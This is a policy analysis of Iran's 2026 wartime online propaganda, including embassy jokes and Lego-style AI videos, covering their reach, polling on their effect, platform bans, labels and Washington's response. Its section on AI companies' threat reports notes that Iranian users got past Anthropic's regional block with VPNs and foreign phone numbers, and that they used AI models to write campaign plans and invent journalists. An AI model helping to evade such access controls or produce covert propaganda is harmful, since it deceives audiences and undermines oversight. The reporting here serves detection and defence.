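ASL19 examined 98 embassies and consulates from 28 February to 10 May. The embassies and consulates published more than 42,600 posts, which drew 597 million views, or about 14,000 per post. The posts drew 23.2 million engagements, including likes, comments, reposts and clicks. That total is far below the 76 million shares ISD reported, which is another reason to doubt ISD's figure, although ISD's list included officials whom ASL19 left out.

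*The AI Propaganda War* (2026), a report by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, gives a figure of 145 million views for 28 February to 7 March. The videos it covers showed invented Iranian strikes on aircraft carriers, Israeli cities and Dubai's Burj Khalifa, along with imaginary stealth bombers. People often apply the figure to the Lego videos, but Explosive Media released its first English-language Lego video only on the last day of that period. TikTok supplied 72% of the views and X less than 10%. Cyabra attributes 18 million potential views to fake accounts, which leaves unclear how much of the footage spread through ordinary users.

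Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* describes a second investigation, which ran to 23 March and found 47 fake accounts with more than 40 million views. The accounts posted fake scenes of military funerals, soldiers in distress and children grieving for a parent in uniform. These fakes were also realistic, so the total doesn't measure views of the Lego content either.

The best available figure for the Lego videos is RRM Canada's estimate of at least 83 million for March, with TikTok again accounting for the largest share. RRM Canada calls this number "users" in one place and "views" in another, though someone who watched ten videos would count as one user but ten views. Because platforms had removed many copies, it also estimates that 200 million users probably saw at least one video, but it does not explain how it reached that number.

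| Source | Material counted | Period in 2026 | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sikora and Bodnar | About 150 official accounts on X | 28 February to 18 April | 896 million |
| ASL19 | 98 embassies and consulates on X | 28 February to 10 May | 597 million |
| ISD | Two networks of about 20 accounts each on X | First month of the war | Over 1 billion |
| Cyabra | Mostly fabricated war footage on four platforms | 28 February to 7 March | 145 million |
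| Cyabra | 47 fake accounts | Up to 23 March | 40 million |
| RRM Canada | Explosive Media's Lego-style videos | March | At least 83 million |

All of these figures count how many times posts were displayed, so someone who saw 30 posts appears 30 times. Adding the figures gives about 2.8 billion, but that total is meaningless. ISD and ASL19 counted many of the same embassies' posts, and embassies shared some of the material from one of the two networks. The periods also overlap, and each platform has its own rules for what counts as a view.

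### Help from the press

News coverage and YouTube's later ban both brought the clips to people who would not have followed an Iranian account. RRM Canada says reports by the BBC, CNN and The New York Times helped the Lego videos spread further. None of the counts above includes people who saw a clip on television.

HonestReporting, the pro-Israel media monitor, accuses some journalists of becoming "unwitting amplifiers" of the propaganda. It criticises every outlet it discusses except CNBC. It faults The New Yorker for letting Explosive Media call itself "totally independent" and for presenting the makers' motives as "pure". It considers a New York Magazine article by Narges Bajoghli too admiring, and finds "a sense of awe" even in the BBC's report, though it credits the BBC with challenging the group.

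The complaint about The New Yorker has some force, because the group soon admitted that the Iranian government was a customer, but the magazine had published its profile by then. HonestReporting gives no figures for how many people found the videos through favourable articles, and a hostile article can also send readers to look for a clip. HonestReporting approvingly reproduces a post in which a critic calls a new Lego video "characteristically impressive propaganda".

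Coverage may also have made the campaign look more persuasive than it was. The Wall Street Journal article in To Vima opens with the claim that Iran is "gaining ground in the information war", and 404 Media declared Iran the winner of the AI slop war. The evidence supports a smaller claim by Jessica Brandt, quoted in Gateway Journalism Review's *War propaganda in the Age of AI*, that the campaign "has been effective in its reach".

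### How many viewers were American

None of the counts includes a figure for the United States. RRM Canada divides views of the Lego videos into Iran, Russia and everywhere else. ASL19 found that 55.6% of the missions' posts were in English and almost 10% in Spanish, but a post's language does not show where its readers live. The busiest accounts belonged to missions in South Africa, Japan, Australia, India and Hungary, each of which had a local audience to address. The CSIS study covered Bluesky, which has many American users, but it measured reposts.

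Some Americans watched and liked the videos. RTÉ says that young Americans were "lapping it up" and quotes a TikTok user who had not expected to get news from Lego videos that year. Word In Black quotes a Threads user who loved all the music, and another who was "conflicted" about enjoying obvious propaganda that expressed their feelings about the Trump administration. These comments are anecdotes, and people who were bored or unmoved had little reason to post.

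The conflicted user liked the video because it matched an opinion they already held. The historian Nicholas Cull told the Gateway Journalism Review that the most powerful propaganda "engages with what an audience already thinks". Such propaganda could make an opponent of the war angrier or more willing to protest without changing how anyone answers a poll. Cull also mentioned the "third person effect", in which people who learn about a powerful form of propaganda worry about how gullible others are. This may be one reason commentators so readily assumed the clips were persuading other people.

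No published survey appears to have asked Americans whether they had seen the Iranian clips, and no published experiment has tested the clips' effect. Both would be straightforward to do. The polling company YouGov had already asked Americans how often they saw Trump's social media posts and shown them three AI-generated videos he had posted, to which most reacted negatively. To test the clips' effect, researchers could show an Iranian Lego video to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated cartoon to another, then ask both groups a week later about the war, Trump and Iran.

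Experiments with chatbots tested a different medium, one that can answer a person's own objections in a way that a two-minute rap cannot. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could persuade people better than debate champions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert nudging.

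Differences between platforms also do not show whether the campaign persuaded Americans. Toufanian and Harty (2026), in *Media Consumption and Views on the Iran War*, report that daily TikTok users largely opposed the war, while daily X users were more likely to support it. The two platforms attract people of different ages and politics, which could explain both results without any Iranian influence. The Lego videos did best on TikTok, so opposition there could reflect persuasion, but the embassies posted mainly on X, where users were more likely to support the war.

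### Opinion of the war

Polls taken at different times offer an indirect test. If the clips turned Americans against the war, opposition should have grown after large numbers of people began seeing them. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews the public polls from March and April and is the source for the CNN, Pew and ABC News/Washington Post figures below. The CBS News result is as reproduced by IBTimes UK.

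| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Question | For the war | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 February | YouGov | Using force to attack Iran | 27% | 49% |
| 28 February–1 March | CNN | Decision to take military action | 41% | 60% |
| 28 February–2 March | YouGov | Using force to attack Iran | 41% | 43% |
| 16–22 March | Pew | Right or wrong decision | 38% | 59% |
| Published by 22 March | CBS News/YouGov | Military action in Iran | 40% | 60% |
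| 17–20 April | YouGov | The war with Iran | 31% | 58% |
| 24–28 April | ABC News/Washington Post | Right thing or mistake | 36% | 61% |
| May | YouGov | The war with Iran | 30% | 60% |

Most of the opposition to the war formed before the embassies' posts reached most of their audience. CNN found opposition at about 60% in the war's first two days, and two large polls had found the same level by 22 March. Engagement with the posts peaked later, on 5 and 7 April, according to ASL19. Around that peak, support for the war fell only slightly in YouGov's polling, from 34% on 7 April to 32% a week later and 31% on 17–20 April.

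The polls do not rule out a smaller effect in March. When the war began, YouGov found 43% of Americans against it and 17% unsure. Since the middle of March, it has found majorities against the war. Explosive Media began releasing videos in English during those weeks. Question wording may explain some of the change, because YouGov's later question used the word "war", which Ramsay and Gallagher found drew less support than "military action". Americans also had more direct reasons to turn against the war. In a Quinnipiac poll from 6 to 8 March, 62% said the administration had not clearly explained why it attacked. *Gas Prices Are Americans' Top Concern in Iran War* (Poushter, Schulman and Prozorovsky, 2026) reports that 69% were very or extremely concerned about higher petrol prices later in March.

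Wide reach can do little to win support for a cause, as the White House's own war videos show. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in March that the videos had generated more than 2 billion impressions in a few days and that people were talking about the war's "tremendous success". If that count is right, the videos drew more than twice the views that ISD recorded for Iranian officials in 50 days, but most Americans still opposed the war.

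Opposition to the war continued long after the clips circulated in the spring. In July, 64% of Americans said the war had not been worth fighting, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026). YouGov reports that the biggest shift was among Republicans who do not identify with MAGA. In April, more of them called the war the right decision than the wrong one, by 18 points, but by 10–13 July more called it wrong, by 20 points. They were among the voters most likely to accept the "Israel First" message. But fighting had resumed on 8 July despite June's interim deal, which is a simpler explanation than the propaganda for why reluctant supporters would turn against the war.

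The war was also one of the reasons Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). Voters could vote against the party because of the war without having seen any of Iran's videos.

### Opinion of Trump

Trump was the campaign's main target, but his overall approval fell only slightly at first. According to Ramsay and Gallagher, the New York Times' average fell from 41% just before the war to 39% on 7 April, then stayed flat for several months. It began falling again in late July, after heavier strikes by both sides had killed several Americans. In June, Sanders and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) reported that most Americans still disapproved of his handling of Iran while his overall approval held steady. Ramsay and Gallagher add that tariffs and the use of lethal force against people protesting over immigration raids were also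 unpopular, so even the small decline cannot be attributed to the war alone, much less to the campaign's jokes about it.

Confidence in Trump's policy towards Iran did fall. Poushter and colleagues put it at 35% in late March, down nine points from August 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 78% to 66%. The interviews ended on 29 March, a week before the embassies' busiest days.

In an ABC News/Washington Post poll in late April, three-quarters of respondents reacted negatively to Trump's own post warning that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and 53% of all respondents reacted strongly negatively. Some of the embassies' popular jokes, including those about the keys and the 8 p.m. deadline, were replies to his threats, so it would be difficult to separate the damage done by those jokes from the damage done by the threats.

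### Iran as the witty underdog

Sikora and Bodnar argue that the rise in engagement suggests Iran's diplomats have changed how people see their country, from a repressive theocracy to an "irreverent, witty underdog" standing up to the United States. They call this rebranding arguably Iran's most notable win in the war. Their evidence is the millions of likes, the new followers and a friendlier reception than Chinese diplomats got when they trolled Americans in the early 2020s.

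The hypothesis is reasonable. A joking underdog is easier to like than a threatening cleric, and people who followed the embassy in South Africa had at least chosen to hear more from it. But views and likes don't measure what people think of Iran's government, and many viewers may just have enjoyed seeing someone make fun of Trump. The Middle East Institute, NUS notes that some of the most effective posts "barely mentioned Iran at all". Emma Briant attributes much of any change to Trump, telling RTÉ that the war itself had turned attention away from the regime's brutality.

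American polls provide little evidence that the public accepted the image of Iran as an underdog. As the war began, YouGov found that 4% of Americans viewed the Iranian government favourably and 75% unfavourably, though 53% viewed the Iranian people favourably. Nobody appears to have published a comparable result from after the April peak. In late March, Poushter and colleagues found that 69% of Americans, and 65% of Democrats, said Iran was not doing enough to avoid civilian casualties. 45% of Americans said the same of the United States.

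One later poll does show a softer view of Iran. In Napolitan News Service's *Iran War Shakes Up Views of Allies and Enemies* (2026), a survey of 1,000 registered voters on 11 and 12 May, 56% called Iran an enemy, down 16 points since January. The share fell 20 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Only 8% called Iran an ally, and 35% chose neither label or were unsure. The share calling Russia an enemy fell 17 points, also to 56%, which Iranian mockery of Trump is unlikely to explain. Whatever softened views of Russia may also have softened views of Iran. The share calling Israel an enemy rose eight points from March, to 21%, so voters had not warmed to every country.

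Answers to these questions also change quickly with events. In January, YouGov found that 36% of Americans considered Iran an enemy. That was half the level in Napolitan's survey the same month, partly because YouGov also let people answer "unfriendly". By the first days of the war, YouGov's figure had risen to 58%. To test ISD's claim, a pollster would have to ask the same people about Iran's government before and after they saw the embassies' posts, and ask separately what they thought of Trump.

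## Bans, labels and counter-satire: what can be done about open mockery

Nobody has shown that the clips changed many American minds, so an expensive or restrictive response would be hard to justify. Jessica Brandt still thinks Washington should respond, partly because other governments may be learning from the clips. Her June article for the Council on Foreign Relations restates her May guest essay in The New York Times.

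### Brandt's argument

Brandt concludes that the tools the US government already has don't work against an embassy's jokes, which neither hide their source nor pretend to be real. Sanctions, public exposure and cyber operations work against campaigns that hide their origin, while deepfake detection, AI labels and watermarks work against content that passes for real. Correcting the record fails too, because "you can't fact-check a joke" and adding context doesn't make it less funny. A superpower that argues with a cartoon of plastic toys also risks looking intimidated. Audiences like an underdog, and the United States cannot credibly claim to be one.

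She says Washington should track such campaigns in real time, using regular threat reports from AI companies, and disrupt the covert networks that operate alongside the open accounts. It should also publicise the Iranian government's repression and rebuild America's overseas public broadcasters and, over time, its appeal abroad. She rules out covert American influence campaigns because she thinks the government is bad at them and would suffer heavily when they were exposed.

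Her premises apply well to embassy jokes such as "We've lost the keys" but less well to the Lego-style videos. Explosive Media at first denied working for the Iranian government, and some of its clips make false claims. Middle East Eye's *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos* describes one that implied that Epstein and his associates were cannibals. There is no evidence for this, and a fact-checker can say so even though the claim appears in a Lego-style animation.

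Brandt plausibly assumes that a rebuttal looks weak, but cites no study of this. The effect probably depends on who replies. A White House spokesman might look rattled when responding to a toy character, but the BBC reporter who challenged the group about its captured-airman clip did not.

### YouTube's ban

YouTube told the news agency AFP that it had suspended Explosive Media's channel on 27 March, according to Arab News' *YouTube terminates pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026). But *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* (Combs, 2026) quotes a post from about 10 April in which the group said its channel "just got taken down again for 'violent content'". The word "again" suggests the group had returned after the first suspension.

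When YouTube confirmed the ban in mid-April, it cited its spam and scam rules instead and did not explain how the group had broken them. The National notes that these rules cover misleading thumbnails, comment spam, unauthorised use of other people's material and financial scams. The stated reason therefore concerns how the account behaved rather than the content of its satire, which a ban for violence would have addressed. YouTube's vague statement leaves other satirists unsure what they may post.

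The complaint about violence became more plausible in July, when the group posted the video in which a medic ticks Lindsey Graham's name off a death list and "Laura" comes next. The Jerusalem Post describes such videos as threats to Laura Loomer and other pro-Israel figures. A platform could reasonably treat naming a person on a death list differently from showing a toy ship exploding, but this video appeared three months after the ban.

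Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, said the ban was meant to "suppress the truth" about an illegal war and shield the American account "from any competing voice", according to Asia Pacific Report's *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video*. Baqaei is a poor advocate for open debate, since his government blocks X and had cut most Iranians off from the internet. Arab America makes a better case. It points out that political satire has always mixed entertainment with commentary, and asks whether platforms apply their rules selectively. There is some evidence of uneven enforcement. In June the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, complained that YouTube was still hosting people whom the United States had sanctioned for supporting the IRGC, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Youtube platforming members sanctioned by US for supporting IRGC, TTP says*.

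The ban did little to keep the videos out of sight. Politico reported on 7 April that the March suspension had "only amplified interest" and that one re-upload had reached 2 million views. This does not prove that the ban enlarged the audience, because nobody knows how many people would have watched the original. But AFP found other creators still sharing the clips widely on YouTube itself, and RRM Canada lists accounts for the group on TikTok, Rumble, Threads, Bluesky, UpScrolled, Spotify and SoundCloud.

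The other large platforms did less or disclosed less. American media reported that Meta had taken down the group's Instagram account, but another account under the group's name was active on 15 April, and Meta did not answer AFP's questions. The group was still posting on X and TikTok in April. The BBC reported that platforms were closing accounts that distributed the videos, but new accounts quickly appeared.

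### Exposure, labels and the right to watch

Exposure gave viewers a reason to doubt that Explosive Media was an independent studio. The BBC got the "customer" admission by asking, and RRM Canada found a personal link to Saeed Jalili's circle in public posts on Telegram and Instagram. Brandt uses the group mainly as an example of open trolling, but she allows for such findings when she recommends exposing the hidden parts of Iran's network. Exposure did not stop the group, which was still presenting itself as independent in interviews in November.

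A "made with AI" label tells viewers nothing new about a Lego cartoon, but labels can do more than Brandt's argument suggests because they can also identify a post's source. CSIS recommends that the US government ask platforms to label state-sponsored posts, for example with verified badges for accounts and digital signatures for videos. It says research has found that people engage less with posts when they know more about the source. Twitter (now X) labelled state-affiliated media until 2023.

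A label naming a video's maker would add little on an embassy's own account, where the name and flag already appear. It would help more when a fan reposts Revayat-e Fath's video and leaves out the maker's name. A digital signature, which is data attached to a file, lets software check who issued the file. But a maker who wants to hide will not sign, and anyone can remove the signature by recording the video off a screen.

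Labels would also need careful wording and placement. "Iranian state media" would suit Revayat-e Fath but not Explosive Media, and a label on the "Blockade" song would belong on the embassy's post, not on Snicklink's original.

American law makes labels easier to defend than removal by the government. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. In 1987 the court let the government keep classifying three Canadian films, about nuclear war and acid rain, as "political propaganda", since the label did not stop anyone from showing them. These rulings limit only the government, so they do not prevent YouTube from closing a channel on its own initiative. They also reflect a good argument for leaving the embassies' posts up, which is that citizens deciding whether to support a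 war have an interest in hearing what the enemy says.

CSIS's proposal for automated detection fits that principle less well. CSIS wants platforms to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to find propaganda networks and flag them for human moderators. In the proposal's heading, CSIS says the government should "require" this, though the text mostly describes working with companies. CSIS also wants platforms to coordinate with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

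An AI agent using criteria like those in CSIS's Bluesky study would probably flag some ordinary Americans, and human reviewers could not easily tell them apart from propagandists. If the department fighting the war helped decide which antiwar accounts to remove, those Americans would have good reason to call it censorship. CSIS acknowledges that labels must respect the First Amendment, but this concern is even stronger for takedowns.

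### What AI companies have reported

Brandt wants AI companies to publish more reports because they can see propagandists using their models to fix code or write performance reviews that boast of their campaigns. Several companies published such reports in 2026. The reports show that Iranian propagandists use Western AI models, but no company appears to have said that its tools were used to make the Lego-style videos.

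Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, mentions political satire by people from Iran, Russia, China and Saudi Arabia. Influence operators had generated content with Google's tools, but Google had not found it in circulation and saw no breakthrough in what the operators could do. In September Google described Iranian operators who used AI to design photorealistic faces for fake online identities, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

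The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed that the company had banned three accounts tied to Iranian state propaganda institutions. The users drew up campaign plans and manuals, and during the war attributed false claims to American research institutes, including CSIS. One user wrote that the job of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". Anthropic's model, Claude, does not generate images, so the company could see only the script for a cartoon.

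OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from 8 October, describes an Iranian operation it calls "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven Western journalists, used their names on nearly 100 articles, and posted more after the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The Iranian operations that Anthropic and OpenAI shut down were covert, the kind Brandt says existing tools can already handle. The Lego videos may be missing from the companies' reports partly because each company sees only what people make with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that propagandists may use different models at different stages of their work. A team could write lyrics with one company's chatbot and animate them with another company's model, or run a freely downloadable model on its own computers,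 where no AI company can monitor its use.

A company might also see a user making a Lego clip and find nothing to report, because mocking a president is not misuse. A user's location is a simpler reason for a ban. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and the users it banned had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get in.

Anthropic adds that most of the influence content it found drew little or no real engagement. Such reports can therefore describe in detail campaigns that hardly anyone saw and miss videos with millions of views. The reports would be more useful for Brandt's purpose if makers of video and music generators also published them.

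### Washington's response

On 30 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable telling every American embassy and consulate to campaign against foreign propaganda. Gedeon (2026) revealed it in the Guardian article *US directs embassies to team up against foreign 'hostility'*. The cable told diplomats to recruit local influencers and academics and to coordinate with the military's psychological operations unit. It also praised Community Notes, the feature that lets X users add corrections to posts.

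Users can expose a fake video of a burning aircraft carrier with a Community Note, but they would have nothing to correct in a joke about lost keys. The plan also relied on the platform where Iran's embassies were doing best, and engagement with their posts peaked about a week later.

The cable drew other objections. Klonick (2026) argues in *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* that until recently no one could have imagined such a cable endorsing one platform by name for diplomacy and psychological operations. A Lawfare newsletter points out that the cable asks individual embassies, many already busy with crises, to take on well-funded campaigns that have run for years. Gedeon says using local influencers would make American-funded messages feel "locally organic". If the influencers do not disclose the funding, this is close to the covert influence that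 Brandt warns against.

The State Department promised to use "every tool in our diplomatic toolkit" while protecting Americans' free expression, according to Raphael Satter of Reuters. But the government had fewer tools than before, because in 2025 the Trump administration had dissolved the FBI's foreign influence task force and closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. That office's predecessor had lost its funding after conservatives accused it of censorship. The real-time tracking Brandt calls for would require rebuilding some of this capacity, with rules that keep officials from interfering with Americans' own speech.

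### Can official jokes work?

CSIS also recommends that the government answer Iranian propaganda with pictures and video, because it found that posts with video did better on Bluesky. It calls for a truthful, bipartisan campaign that includes verified combat footage to counter AI fakes.

Releasing real footage is a sensible way to counter an invented strike, but it does not counter a cartoon of Trump in tears. Bipartisan support would also be hard to get for a war that most Americans opposed. The White House's war videos had already failed to win over the public. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, says posts by Trump and his administration alienated religious leaders and former allies, and quotes one critic who called the mixture of film clips and real bombing "sickening".

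Cory Alpert, who served in the Biden administration, argues in the University of Melbourne article that Trump's AI videos work on followers who already want to believe in what they show. On this view, official memes can rouse supporters but are unlikely to sway anyone else. Washington could also easily look cruel when it joked about a country it was bombing, a problem Iran's embassies did not have.

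A better official joke would need to be based on something true. American diplomats could have asked why Iran's embassies were posting on X all day when Iranians at home could not open it. That joke would publicise repression, which is Brandt's third task, but it would not answer anyone's objections to the war. Independent comedians may be better placed to make such jokes because they can mock Tehran and Washington in the same sketch, though they would lose much of that advantage if they took government funding.

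### Could China copy the method?

Brandt asks whether China will try the Iranian approach. China's diplomats appear to have dropped the combative "wolf warrior" style of the Covid years after it provoked a backlash. AI could help them write more fluently for foreign audiences.

Chinese propagandists are already trying to make English-language cartoons with AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and asked for comic strips about electricity prices and a power grid operator's capacity auctions. The other made political cartoons about tariffs and told ChatGPT to show only Trump, not Xi Jinping. OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified drew little or no observable engagement.

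This is only an indirect test of Brandt's warning, because these operators hid behind fake accounts with few followers, whereas Iran's embassies joked under their own names. But it shows that AI tools alone are not enough. Capacity auctions are hard to joke about, while the Iranians had a war followed around the world and an opponent who gave them new material almost daily.

China would also find it harder to play the underdog against the United States, except perhaps in a crisis that Washington appeared to have started. The easiest part of Iran's method to copy is reposting other people's jokes, which doesn't require AI. A Chinese embassy could, for example, share an American comedian's sketch about tariffs.
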